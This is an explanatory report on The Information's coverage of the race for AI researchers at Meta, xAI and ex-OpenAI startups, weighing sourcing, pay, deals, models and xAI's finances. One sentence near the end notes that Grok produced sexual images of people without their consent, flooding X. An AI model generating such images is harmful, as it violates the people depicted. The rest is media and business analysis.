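# The Information's reporting on the competition for AI researchers at Meta, xAI and startups founded by former OpenAI leaders

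## What The Information is and how its reports can be checked

The Information is a subscription news publication that covers technology companies. Jessica Lessin, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, launched it in late 2013. Between 2024 and 2026, its reporters wrote often about the competition for AI researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; xAI, Elon Musk's AI company; and Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, two startups founded by former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These stories can appear before a company has announced anything. They tend to rely on internal documents and on insiders whom the reader cannot identify, and they are behind a paywall, so deciding how far to trust one takes some care.

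### Ownership and income

Lessin bet that a small readership would pay a lot. A subscription cost $399 a year and the site carried no advertising, at a time when Digiday observed that most web publishers were chasing pageviews. Just over a year after the launch, Lessin said subscribers numbered in the low thousands. Paywalls of that period usually let visitors read a few articles free. Owens writes in *Inside The Information's paywall strategy* that Lessin was among the first to put a site's entire library behind a paywall. Digiday's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism* reported that, five years after the launch, subscriptions still brought in over 90 per cent of revenue and the newsroom had 23 reporters. Nieman Lab (2021) described the company as profitable, ad-free and wholly owned by Lessin.

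The income has since become more mixed. Roush (2026), in *The Information's Lessin explains its growth*, reports that revenue and profit rose 30 per cent in the first half of 2026 and that the growth came from advertising and sponsorship. Lessin called subscriptions "the harder part of the business". On The Information's "About" page, she says that it has no venture capital or corporate owner, and that it sometimes does business deals with companies it covers, such as event sponsorships, but these never affect coverage. Outsiders cannot directly test whether the deals affect coverage, and this matters more now than when readers supplied nine-tenths of the money.

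Lessin is a friend of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which further complicates The Information's coverage of the company. Her husband was a vice president at Facebook from 2010 to 2014 and now invests in startups, according to The Information's *Sam Lessin* profile page. In July 2025 the publication started TITV, a live video show meant to give subscribers a look inside the newsroom, according to Axios' *The Information launches new video product called TITV* (2025). Lessin interviewed Zuckerberg on the first episode. The sound failed, and the transcript published the next day did not mention their friendship. Status, a media newsletter, reported that this made journalists uneasy, and *The Information's Lessin criticized for not disclosing Zuckerberg friendship* (Roush, 2025) relayed the criticism to a trade audience.

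Lessin told the columnist Ben Smith that she does not consider her relationship with Zuckerberg a conflict of interest and that she recuses herself where something could get in the way. She also pointed to tough stories about Meta. In the summer of 2025, for example, The Information published a Meta AI researcher's warning of a "metastatic cancer" in the company's culture. For news of hires, a bigger concern than soft coverage is probably that Zuckerberg benefits when people hear his recruiting is going well, and a friend of his runs the outlet that often breaks the news.

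### Formats and reporters

The publication's main product is the exclusive, its label for a story it says it was first to report. Reporters also write short briefings, such as "Meta Announces New Superintelligence Lab", and newsletters. According to The Information's newsletter page, AI Agenda goes out four times a week and Dealmaker, which covers startup investing, goes out twice. The Pro subscription includes a library of more than 60 org charts, which show who reports to whom inside a company. In October 2026, The Information listed Pro at $999 a year, with a special offer of $749, while the ordinary subscription still cost $399.

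The same reporting can appear in several of these formats. When Lessin and Stephanie Palazzolo learned that the designer Jony Ive and OpenAI's Sam Altman were discussing an AI device, the news ran as an exclusive, as a briefing with nearly the same headline, and again in AI Agenda, as Palazzolo's article list at The Information shows. The three items are not separate confirmations, because they share the same reporting.

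Palazzolo writes AI Agenda and was a technology investment banker at Morgan Stanley before becoming a journalist, which is useful experience for covering funding rounds. Theo Wayt, who used to cover Amazon, now covers Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, according to his profile at The Information. Cory Weinberg and Katie Roof write Dealmaker.

Kalley Huang covered Meta through the hiring rush of 2025 and left that December for *The New York Times*. In the newspaper's announcement, reproduced in *Huang rejoins NY Times to cover Apple* (Roush, 2025), the *Times* reporter Mike Isaac said that Huang's Meta reporting "routinely made me jealous". Isaac was welcoming a new colleague, but he had also competed with Huang on the same beat. The advertisement for a successor, published in *The Information seeks a Meta reporter* (Roush, 2025), asked for two scoops or one high-impact feature a month. That quota rewards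 speed, which is one more reason to check how many sources a given story has. Jyoti Mann, formerly of Business Insider, took over the beat in January 2026.

### Why a researcher's change of job is news

By 2025 a few hundred researchers could command pay that had once gone only to founders and star traders. Training a leading AI model takes computing hardware worth billions of dollars. Very few people have experience doing it, and much of the knowledge of how to do it well stays inside the companies that have done it. Wagner (2025) noted in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that OpenAI credited just over 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers). Compared with the cost of the hardware, even an enormous salary is a modest expense if it prevents a wasted training run.

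Quartz repeated rumours that Meta's signing bonuses and first-year packages went as high as $100 million. The Decoder (2025) reported that some packages included stock that vested immediately, so recruits owned it outright on arrival. Fortune (2026) explained that this puts startups at a disadvantage because researchers at Google or Meta can sell their shares, sometimes within months, while options in a young laboratory may never be worth anything. Money did not settle every case, as some OpenAI employees doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta.

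People who follow AI safety read this news because a handful of companies build the strongest AI systems, and how carefully they do it depends a good deal on who directs the work and whom that person answers to. Staff moves are evidence about both, and they often become public well before a model does. Funding news gives a sense of how long a company can keep buying computing power, and which investors or parent company can press it for results.

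### How to weigh a report

The 2008 edition of the Reuters *Handbook of Journalism* calls anonymous sources "the weakest sources" and prefers named people to unnamed ones and two sources to one. It allows a story from a single unnamed person only in exceptional cases, when a trusted source has direct knowledge, and only after a special authorisation. It also tells reporters to ask what each source stands to gain, and gives the example of a banker whose bonus may depend on how good a deal they negotiate. The same question applies to sources in stories about AI companies. An investor in a startup may want a high valuation reported while the funding round is still open, and a researcher with two job offers may want both employers to know.

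According to *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025), senior editors at the American broadcaster NPR must approve each unnamed source, and the story must give a specific reason for the anonymity. The Information often says less about its sources. "A person familiar with" a matter could be someone directly involved in it or a colleague who was not.

The "Exclusive" label is no guide to any of this, since it concerns only who was first. These six stories from a list at The Information all carried it within three weeks of 2025:

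| Story | Basis in the opening lines | What the reporters assert |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce blocks AI rivals from Slack data | A public disclosure by Salesforce | A completed change |
| Nike will sell on Amazon again | An Amazon spokesperson | A plan that Amazon confirms |
| JPMorgan lends over $7 billion for an OpenAI data centre | Two people with direct knowledge | An agreement |
| Meta takes 49% of Scale AI for $14.8 billion | Two people familiar with the matter | An agreement |
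| You.com raises money at a $1.4 billion valuation | People familiar with the discussions | Talks |
| Amazon develops software for delivery robots | One person who has worked on it | Work in progress |

The verb in a report matters as much as the number of sources. If The Information reports that a deal has been "agreed", the next announcement will show whether that was right. "In talks" is much harder to get wrong. The story about You.com, for example, would still have been accurate if the investor had walked away the following week. It would therefore be a mistake to cite a valuation from talks as the price of a completed deal.

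Two sources can also be right about a deal but wrong about its price. On 10 June 2025, Weinberg reported that Meta would pay $14.8 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training models, and give Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, a top position. Eighteen days later, The Information gave the price as $14.3 billion, though the stake and Wang's move had both held up. The terms may have changed, or the first figure may have been slightly wrong from the start. Two people who have read the same draft term sheet can easily repeat the same mistake.

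The number of sources can also differ between claims in the same report. In August 2025 The Information reported that Meta was planning its fourth AI reorganisation in six months. Reuters' *Meta plans fourth restructuring of AI efforts in six months* (2025) cites three people for the overhaul and two for its division into four groups.

Documents are better evidence than recollections because their wording is fixed, though an internal memo still reflects what its author wanted the staff to believe. A specific denial from a company ought to lower a reader's confidence in a report. "Declined to comment" is compatible with the story being true or false, and a failure to reply on a weekend is even weaker evidence. Later events are usually the best check. A researcher who has changed employers turns up at the new one within weeks, although the reason for the move may never become public.

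Non-subscribers can read only the opening paragraphs of most of The Information's articles, so they learn many of the details only from other outlets' summaries. A hasty summary can leave out the number of sources or caveats from lower in the article, and can fail to distinguish talks from an agreement. Reuters tells its journalists in its handbook that when they pick up a rival's story they should name the rival, try to confirm the facts and make it clear if they could not. Newspapers that print the same Reuters text should be counted together as one report.

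### Four researchers, June 2025

On Saturday 28 June 2025, Huang reported in The Information that Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren had each agreed to join Meta. The story, headlined "Meta Hires Four More OpenAI Researchers", was later confirmed. It relied on one unnamed source, "a person familiar with their hiring", whose employer and motive are unknown. But the claim was very easy to check, because Huang gave four full names and stated without hedging that each researcher had agreed to join.

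Reuters (2025) summarised the story in a few paragraphs. As its handbook asks, it said that The Information had cited one person, that neither Meta nor OpenAI had immediately responded, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. People who read this summary learned that the report existed, but had no more evidence for it than Huang's readers did.

Bloomberg provided some corroboration at 2.19 that afternoon, New York time. In *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, Gurman and Wagner (2025) named the same four researchers, citing their own "people with knowledge of the matter", and credited The Information with publishing earlier that day. They also reported that the four had signed on the Friday, which Huang's opening paragraphs do not mention, and explained that their sources were anonymous because Meta had not announced the hires. Meta declined to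 comment. Outsiders cannot rule out that the two newsrooms spoke to some of the same people, but a second pair of reporters, with more than one source, had satisfied themselves that the story was right.

Evidence also came from OpenAI the same weekend, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". WIRED obtained the message, and Quartz linked it to the four departures. The message is documentary evidence, and Chen had little reason to exaggerate Meta's success to his own researchers. The Decoder reported that he also told employees the company was "recalibrating comp". In a memo to Meta's staff on 30 June, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division the recruits were joining.

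Zuckerberg confirmed Zhao's hiring on the record in late July. He announced on Threads, Meta's social network, that Zhao was the new lab's chief scientist, had co-founded it and had been its "lead scientist from day one". According to Wagner, Zhao would report to Wang. If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, the most important fact about the June hires was that one of the four would lead the lab's science. Neither Huang's opening paragraphs nor the Bloomberg story included that fact.

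## Meta's superintelligence lab: the hiring of 2025 and what followed

Zhao and the other three recruits were joining a division that began when Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025 and Alexandr Wang gave up running Scale to lead Meta's AI work. The Information reported that Zuckerberg had been asking Wang for advice because Llama, Meta's language model, was falling behind OpenAI's models, particularly on complex tasks. Wang was a surprising person to ask. Huang and Weinberg called him "essentially a business guy with technical chops", and his company hired experts to improve other firms' models.

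Zuckerberg and Wang gave their own account in October 2026 on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, which Witman (2026) relayed in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. In April 2025, soon after Llama 4's lukewarm reception, Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised building a small team of very good people and being willing to start from scratch. Their account agrees with The Information's reporting at the time, though by October 2026 both men had an interest in making the decision sound deliberate.

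### The Scale AI deal

On 8 June 2025 Bloomberg reported, in a story that Fortune (2025) republished, that Meta and Scale were in talks over an investment that could exceed $10 billion. Two days later Weinberg reported that the companies had reached an agreement, and gave the price and the size of the stake. Semafor credited The Information with being first to report that Meta would own just under half of Scale. Weinberg also reported that the deal had an odd structure, in which Meta's cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders and they would keep their shares. Investors such as Accel and Index Ventures would get a large payout without having to sell the company.

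Weinberg's figures were slightly inconsistent. He put Scale's new value at $28 billion, and 49 per cent of that is about $13.7 billion, roughly $1 billion less than the $14.8 billion he gave as the price. This discrepancy was a reason, on 10 June, to treat the price as provisional. The final figures are consistent. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the valuation at more than $29 billion, which makes 49 per cent worth a little over $14.2 billion, and Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Scale, gives the investment as $14.35 billion.

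Axios also reported that Meta's stake carried no votes. A person familiar with the terms told the newsletter Newcomer that Meta would transfer the votes to Wang, who would control Scale while working for its largest customer-investor (*Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*).

On 16 June Weinberg followed up in The Information with an exclusive on the bargaining. According to its headline, Meta accepted a high price and then asked for more in return. According to a summary by TheFly, a financial news service, talks started in mid-April, Zuckerberg floated an investment of $5 billion in early May, and Wang countered with $20 billion. The April date matches Zuckerberg's later recollection. The two offers are much harder to check than the final price, since neither company had reason to publish them. The final price was closer to Wang's figure than to Zuckerberg's, which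 makes Wang look like a good negotiator, so it would help to know who supplied the figures.

It is less clear what Meta got for the money besides Wang. Semafor described the investment as partly an advance payment for training data. But TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* cited several sources who said that researchers in TBD Lab, the group under Wang that builds Meta's largest models, thought Scale's data was poor and preferred to buy from its competitors Surge and Mercor. If the researchers were right, Meta paid most of the $14.3 billion for one executive and the people he could attract.

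### The recruits and their pay

In a memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), with Wang as chief AI officer and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, leading products and applied research. The memo, which CNBC published, listed 11 new researchers and their past work: seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice startup Sesame. Together they had experience of most stages of building a model. Trapit Bansal had worked on reinforcement learning for OpenAI's reasoning models, Huiwen Chang on image generation in GPT-4o, and Jack Rae on the initial training of Google's Gemini. Joel Pobar had worked at Anthropic on inference, which means running a finished model efficiently.

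Palazzolo and Huang reviewed the recruits in AI Agenda that week, under the headline "What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At". The Information counted two executives and 14 researchers, three more researchers than the memo listed. The extra three were probably Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, whose move from OpenAI's Zurich office was already public. The reporters estimated that the researchers would "likely cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars" in bonuses, salaries and shares.

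That estimate helps in judging Sam Altman's claim, made on his brother's podcast on 17 June, that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. According to The Verge, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees at an internal meeting that Altman was being dishonest. Bosworth said that only a few people in senior roles could get offers that large, and that the money came as a package with several parts. Beyer wrote on X that he and his two colleagues had not received $100 million for signing and called the story "fake news".

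All three men had interests to protect. Altman wanted his staff to feel valuable and loyal, while Bosworth was speaking to employees who might reasonably have asked for the same money. Their statements conflict less than they appear to, because $100 million in shares over several years is not a signing bonus. Giving each of the 14 researchers $100 million would also cost $1.4 billion, well above "hundreds of millions", so either The Information's estimate was far too low or most of the 14 got much less than Altman's figure. Some later offers exceeded $100 million. *The New York Times* reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

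### Reports from inside the company

Tijmen Blankevoort, who had worked on Llama and had resigned, wrote the essay that compared Meta's culture to metastatic cancer. *Meta researcher criticizes company's AI culture in scathing essay* (2025), an AI-assisted summary from Investing.com, says he posted about 2,000 words on Meta's internal message board. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone in the generative AI division who truly enjoyed being there, and that most of its staff did not know what their mission was. NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025) quotes his complaint of a "culture of fear" but makes the small error of calling the essay a farewell email.

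The Information had the text of Blankevoort's essay, so there is little doubt about what he wrote, and its reporters had heard similar complaints from others about infighting and burnout. But he was writing about the division of nearly 2,000 people that had built Llama, and Zuckerberg had already started to build a new lab over it. The essay is better evidence of why Zuckerberg wanted to start again than of what the new recruits found when they arrived.

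A few days later, in mid-July, *The New York Times* reported that Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, in favour of a closed one. Meta replied that its position on open models had not changed. Llama was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported nine months later that the lab's first model was proprietary, though Zuckerberg promised that the family would include new open ones. *Life After Llama* reports that the change worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

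Huang's report of 15 August on a fourth restructuring in six months was much easier to test. The Information named the four groups into which Meta would divide MSL, and four days later Wang sent staff a memo, which other outlets obtained:

| Huang's forecast, 15 August | Wang's memo, 19 August |
|---|---|
| A new lab known as TBD Lab, short for "to be determined" | TBD Lab, under Wang |
| A team for products, including the Meta AI assistant | Products and Applied Research, under Nat Friedman |
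| A team for infrastructure | MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani |
| Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), for longer-term work | FAIR, under Rob Fergus |

All four matched, down to the placeholder name. The memo also announced the breakup of AGI Foundations, the team that had been responsible for Llama. The memo is not enough to confirm that this was the fourth restructuring, since the count depends on how big a change has to be to qualify. Meta's executives had presumably settled the plan by the time Huang heard of it. Reuters relayed the report, so non-subscribers could also read about the new structure before Wang sent the memo.

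### Departures, job cuts and the org chart

By late August 2025, news coverage had turned to departures. *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, in the *Financial Times*, reported that a handful of new AI staff had decided to leave after brief stays, and named Ethan Knight and Avi Verma. Other outlets wrote of an exodus. The Verge then checked three people who had supposedly left TBD Lab and found that two of them had never started there. People who accept a job and then change their minds are a loss for the recruiter, but they have no experience of working in the lab. That left one departure from a group of several dozen, which is too few to call an exodus.

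The *Financial Times* reported in the same story that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI within days of arriving at Meta, and that Meta gave him the title of chief scientist shortly afterwards. Zuckerberg's statement that Zhao had been lead scientist "from day one" may still be true, but if the newspaper's sources were right, it omits the threat that preceded the title.

The larger losses were among people who had been at Meta before the new lab. In *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, Huang and Weinberg reported unrest over the rules for publishing research. On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make decisions. In November Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and best-known scientist, announced that he was leaving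 to start a company.

TBD Lab was also physically separate from the rest of Meta. In the summer of 2025 The Information reported that employees had to pass two layers of security and have badges with special privileges to enter the lab's area, near the offices of Meta's top executives. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* summarises a *New York Times* report from that December, which also said the lab was next to Zuckerberg's office. The *Times* reported that Wang had privately disagreed with Bosworth and with Chris Cox, the chief product officer, over whether the lab should concentrate on catching up with OpenAI and Google or on improving Meta's advertising and social media.

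The Information says its org chart of the division, which Mann and Huang compiled and last updated on 23 January 2026, shows more than 60 leaders and researchers, nearly 30 of whom report directly to Wang. Meeting each of them for half an hour a week would take Wang about 15 hours, so he probably cannot supervise most of them closely. This very flat structure fits the advice in his memo to Zuckerberg, and the chart lets outsiders check whether Meta followed it. Readers who compare successive versions can also spot departures and demotions that Meta never announces.

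But the chart covers only a small part of the division, which CNBC put at just under 3,000 people after the October cuts. It cannot show who decides how to divide up the computing power, which may matter more in an AI lab than who reports to whom. It also dates quickly. By April, according to Fortune (2026), Meta had a second AI unit working alongside Wang's. Its job was to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for the models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging.

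### The Muse models

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Version 1.1 followed on 9 July and version 1.3 on 2 September. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index*, counts version 1.3 as the fourth Spark release in five months. Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full came out on 12 October, and the small, cheap Muse Ember on 9 November. The app called simply "Muse" is a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. Witman reports that it had 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks.

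The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. It revised the index twice in the first week of September, and its home page says that the second revision replaced one test and upgraded another. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in early September. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives 44 to Muse Wonder, a newer model which Meta calls more capable. The newer model's score is lower because the index changed, not because Meta's models got worse. By November, Meta's own page listed Spark 1.3 at 37, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026).

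Muse Wonder scored 44 on the November index, well below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis also tested that month. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports a closer score of 56 for Muse Wonder Full at its launch. Meta offered the Full version only to subscribers of its coding product, Muse Code. Sixteen months after the first hires, Meta had a model close to the leaders but not the best one.

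These numbers are weak evidence of whether the hiring succeeded. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits teams across the company. Witman puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion the year before. The researchers' pay is tiny by comparison, and the hardware could account for more of a model's improvement than they do. The staff also kept changing. Meta hired Luke Metz, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, in August 2026, so he can have contributed little to a model that came out in October. Meta also needs the models to improve its products, which an index of benchmarks does not measure.

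Isolating the recruits' contribution would require knowing what the old Llama team could have built with the same computing power. The closest comparison is Meta's statement, which Fortune reported in April, that Muse Spark's methods reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This accounts for the extra hardware, but the figure comes from Meta, and the old team would also have learned something in the year between the two models.

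## xAI: its funding, its staff losses and its absorption into SpaceX

Meta can pay for its data centres out of advertising profits, but xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, has had to raise most of its money from investors and lenders. Investors and lenders ask to see a company's figures before committing money, and many of the stories about xAI's finances came from people who had seen its figures. Readers can now check much of this reporting, because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and in May published a prospectus, the document with audited accounts that a company files before selling shares to the public.

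### The funding rounds of 2024

In late April 2024 The Information reported that xAI was close to raising $6 billion at a valuation of $18 billion before the new investment, citing two people close to the deal. One of them named Sequoia Capital as an investor, and the other expected the round to close within two weeks. xAI announced the $6 billion round on 26 May, a couple of weeks later than that source had expected. Sequoia was among the investors, and Musk confirmed the $18 billion valuation on X.

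Later that year The Information reported that xAI had discussed raising $5 billion at a valuation of about $45 billion. One person familiar with the discussions gave the reporters the price, and a second, who had already invested in xAI, named several possible investors. Two people who had heard about the deal from xAI's leaders said that "strategic" investors might take part, but the reporters could not identify them. On 23 December xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, and that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were the strategic investors.

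The Information's $45 billion valuation also matches a later report if it was a pre-money figure. Arroyo and Shah (2025), in *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt*, a Bloomberg story, reported that xAI had told investors it was worth $51 billion at the end of 2024, which is the $45 billion plus the $6 billion raised. The opening of The Information's story does not specify whether its figure was pre-money or post-money, a difference of about 13 per cent.

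SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus dated 3 June, provides a rough check on both rounds. Its accounts treat SpaceX, xAI and X as a single company in every year shown. Proceeds from selling shares rose by $12.3 billion in 2024. SpaceX does not divide that sum between the businesses, but two rounds of $6 billion would explain nearly all of it.

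### Cash burn and Musk's denials

In June 2025, Arroyo and Shah of Bloomberg were the first to report how quickly xAI was using up this money. They wrote that the company was spending $1 billion a month more than it took in and expected the shortfall to reach about $13 billion for the year. It had raised $14 billion in equity since 2023 and had $4 billion of that left at the start of 2025. A spokesperson declined to comment. Musk wrote that "Bloomberg is talking nonsense", but did not identify any incorrect figure.

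The reporters' sources had seen financial details that xAI was giving to investors as it tried to raise $9.3 billion in debt and equity, of which $5 billion was to be debt. SpaceX's prospectus lists the same amount of debt, made up of $2 billion of loans and $3 billion of notes, all dating from June 2025. Four-fifths of it carried a fixed interest rate of 12.5 per cent, a high rate that fits Bloomberg's account of hesitant lenders.

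In January 2026 Bloomberg reported, from internal documents, that xAI had spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. This works out at about $0.87 billion a month, somewhat below the earlier figure. Comparing either number with the prospectus is harder than it looks, because SpaceX gives several measures and none of them is called cash burn. These are the 2025 results for its AI segment, which combines xAI with X:

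| Measure | What it counts | 2025 total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | Running costs, including depreciation and staff shares, less revenue | $6.4 billion | $0.53 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA loss | The operating loss without depreciation, staff shares and restructuring charges | $1.2 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Capital spending | Data centres, chips and other equipment | $12.7 billion | $1.06 billion |

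The loss in the first row, half a billion dollars a month, understates the cash xAI needed. Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over the years in which the company uses it, but xAI had to pay when it bought the chip. The sum of the second and third rows, $14 billion, or $1.16 billion a month, better approximates cash burn, although it leaves out interest and includes X. That total is close to the $13 billion that Bloomberg reported, so Musk's description of the report as "nonsense" is very hard to defend.

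The $7.8 billion is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If Bloomberg's documents used a similar measure, xAI must have spent about $6 billion in the last three months of the year. That is possible, since the AI segment's capital spending was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The documents may also have left out X or treated leased chips differently.

Musk also denied a November 2025 CNBC report that xAI had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $230 billion, replying "False". *The Wall Street Journal* reported within days that xAI was in advanced talks on the same terms, and on 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Musk's denial may have been narrowly correct, because the round had not closed in November and the final amount was larger. But anyone who took it to mean that no such round was coming would have been wrong.

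### The merger, the Valor lease and the debt

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, paying in shares. The deal reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* (2026). The xAI figure is weak evidence for CNBC's valuation, because Musk controlled both companies.

The Information's biggest contribution on xAI's finances was to report on SpaceX's prospectus before the public could read it. SpaceX sent its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the American stock-market regulator on 30 March, and Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) dates the first public version to 20 May. Valida Pau and Cory Weinberg reviewed the confidential document for The Information and reported that SpaceX's debt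 had risen from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, and that $4.5 billion of it came from a lease with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that had also backed xAI.

The lease works much like a loan secured on computer chips. In November 2025 a subsidiary of xAI sold AI equipment for cash and then leased it back. Accounting rules don't treat such a deal as a sale if the seller keeps nearly all the benefit of using the asset, so SpaceX keeps the equipment on its balance sheet and records the cash as debt. Each rent payment goes partly towards interest and partly towards paying off that debt.

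SpaceX's prospectus lists three equipment leases with Valor, under which SpaceX will pay about $20.2 billion in total ($7.0 billion, $6.6 billion and $6.6 billion). That total covers all payments over the lives of the leases, including interest. It partly overlaps with the $4.5 billion, which is what SpaceX owed on the November deal at the end of 2025, so the two figures can't be added together.

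Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and entities connected with him held 7.3 per cent of its Class A shares before the public offering. He therefore had an interest on both sides of the leases. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the lease payments, which protects Valor if xAI runs short of money.

Pau and Weinberg's totals match the public prospectus, where debt and finance leases rise from $14.2 billion in 2024 to $23.3 billion in 2025. They mistakenly wrote that the increase illustrated how much the purchase of xAI had added to SpaceX's obligations. The accounts combine the companies in earlier years too, so the 2024 total already includes about $12.6 billion that X owed, mostly from Musk's purchase of Twitter. The $9.1 billion increase is new borrowing during 2025, almost entirely xAI's $5 billion of loans and notes and the $4.5 billion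 from the November lease deal, less some small repayments.

Excluding finance leases, all but about $55 million of the $22 billion of debt at the end of 2025 came from X and xAI. Taking on that debt in the merger put SpaceX in technical default on its own bank credit line. The banks waived the default on 2 March 2026, and SpaceX used a new $20 billion loan to pay off the most expensive borrowing. The new loan had an effective interest rate of 4.58 per cent at the end of March, so xAI's debt became far cheaper with SpaceX's backing.

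### Hiring, reorganisations and departures

The Information's reporting on xAI's staff is harder to check against financial accounts, but some of it came from public sources. In August 2025 Theo Wayt reported that xAI had hired at least 40 former Google employees since 2023, including at least 19 researchers and engineers in 2025. Wayt counted them from posts and profiles on LinkedIn and X. His count leaves out people who don't list their employer there, so the true numbers may be higher. A person with direct knowledge said xAI had also recruited aggressively from Meta, Amazon and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

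The Information ran the story because Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had come from Google, had just announced that he was leaving. Another co-founder, Christian Szegedy, had left three months earlier. The Information's org chart from later in 2025 named more than 20 executives at xAI and X. In the accompanying text, Wayt wrote that Musk had been paying closer attention to xAI, which had led to frequent reorganisations, demotions and firings among the teams building its models and products. The teams at X and xAI still worked largely separately, although xAI had bought X in March.

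Half of xAI's founding team had left by 11 February 2026, most recently Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) in Fortune. Musk told staff that day that he was dividing xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, video, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. The Information reported the restructuring as an exclusive, but Musk also published a recording of the meeting on X. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes his explanation that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

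Musk wrote on X that the reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", which suggests that he decided who would go. Fortune (2026) called the exact reasons unclear but noted reports of tension over the pace of product development. Both could be true, since a researcher who disagrees with Musk about deadlines might resign shortly before being dismissed.

The leadership changed quickly between two versions of the next org chart, *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026). In the 27 February version, Wayt listed more than 50 executives at the merged company and noted that two of the remaining co-founders, Guodong Zhang and Toby Pohlen, had taken on bigger roles. In the 7 May version, Wayt noted that every co-founder except Musk had left, as had xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive, was running the lab.

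Wayt also reported in The Information that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the merger, in addition to the co-founders. The count came from several people with knowledge of the moves, and the headline listed Meta and Thinking Machines among the companies hiring those who left. The figure combines layoffs, firings and resignations, so it is a poor measure of how many people wanted to leave. Readers would also need to know how many researchers the lab started with to judge the scale of the loss.

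None of these stories is about xAI's safety staff. They list executives and count departures, but do not show how many people worked on preventing misuse of Grok or whether those people could delay a release. This is a significant gap, given that X had been flooded with sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent, as Fortune noted in February. Readers might want to know who was responsible for preventing that and whether they still worked at xAI.

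### xAI and Anthropic

In June 2026 Grace Kay reported in The Information that xAI had long used technology from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to develop its own products. According to The Decoder's summary, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI trained these models directly on Claude's answers. This technique is called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic withdrew xAI's access in January, but the use continued.

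Kay's evidence is strong for a story of this kind. Six people involved with the work described it, and people seldom invent stories of their own misconduct, although former employees may have grievances. Musk had also admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard industry practice. Kay also reported that the team responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had shrunk to fewer than five people. Four leaders of the Grok coding effort had left within months, and an employee had accidentally deleted training data, losing two or three weeks of work.

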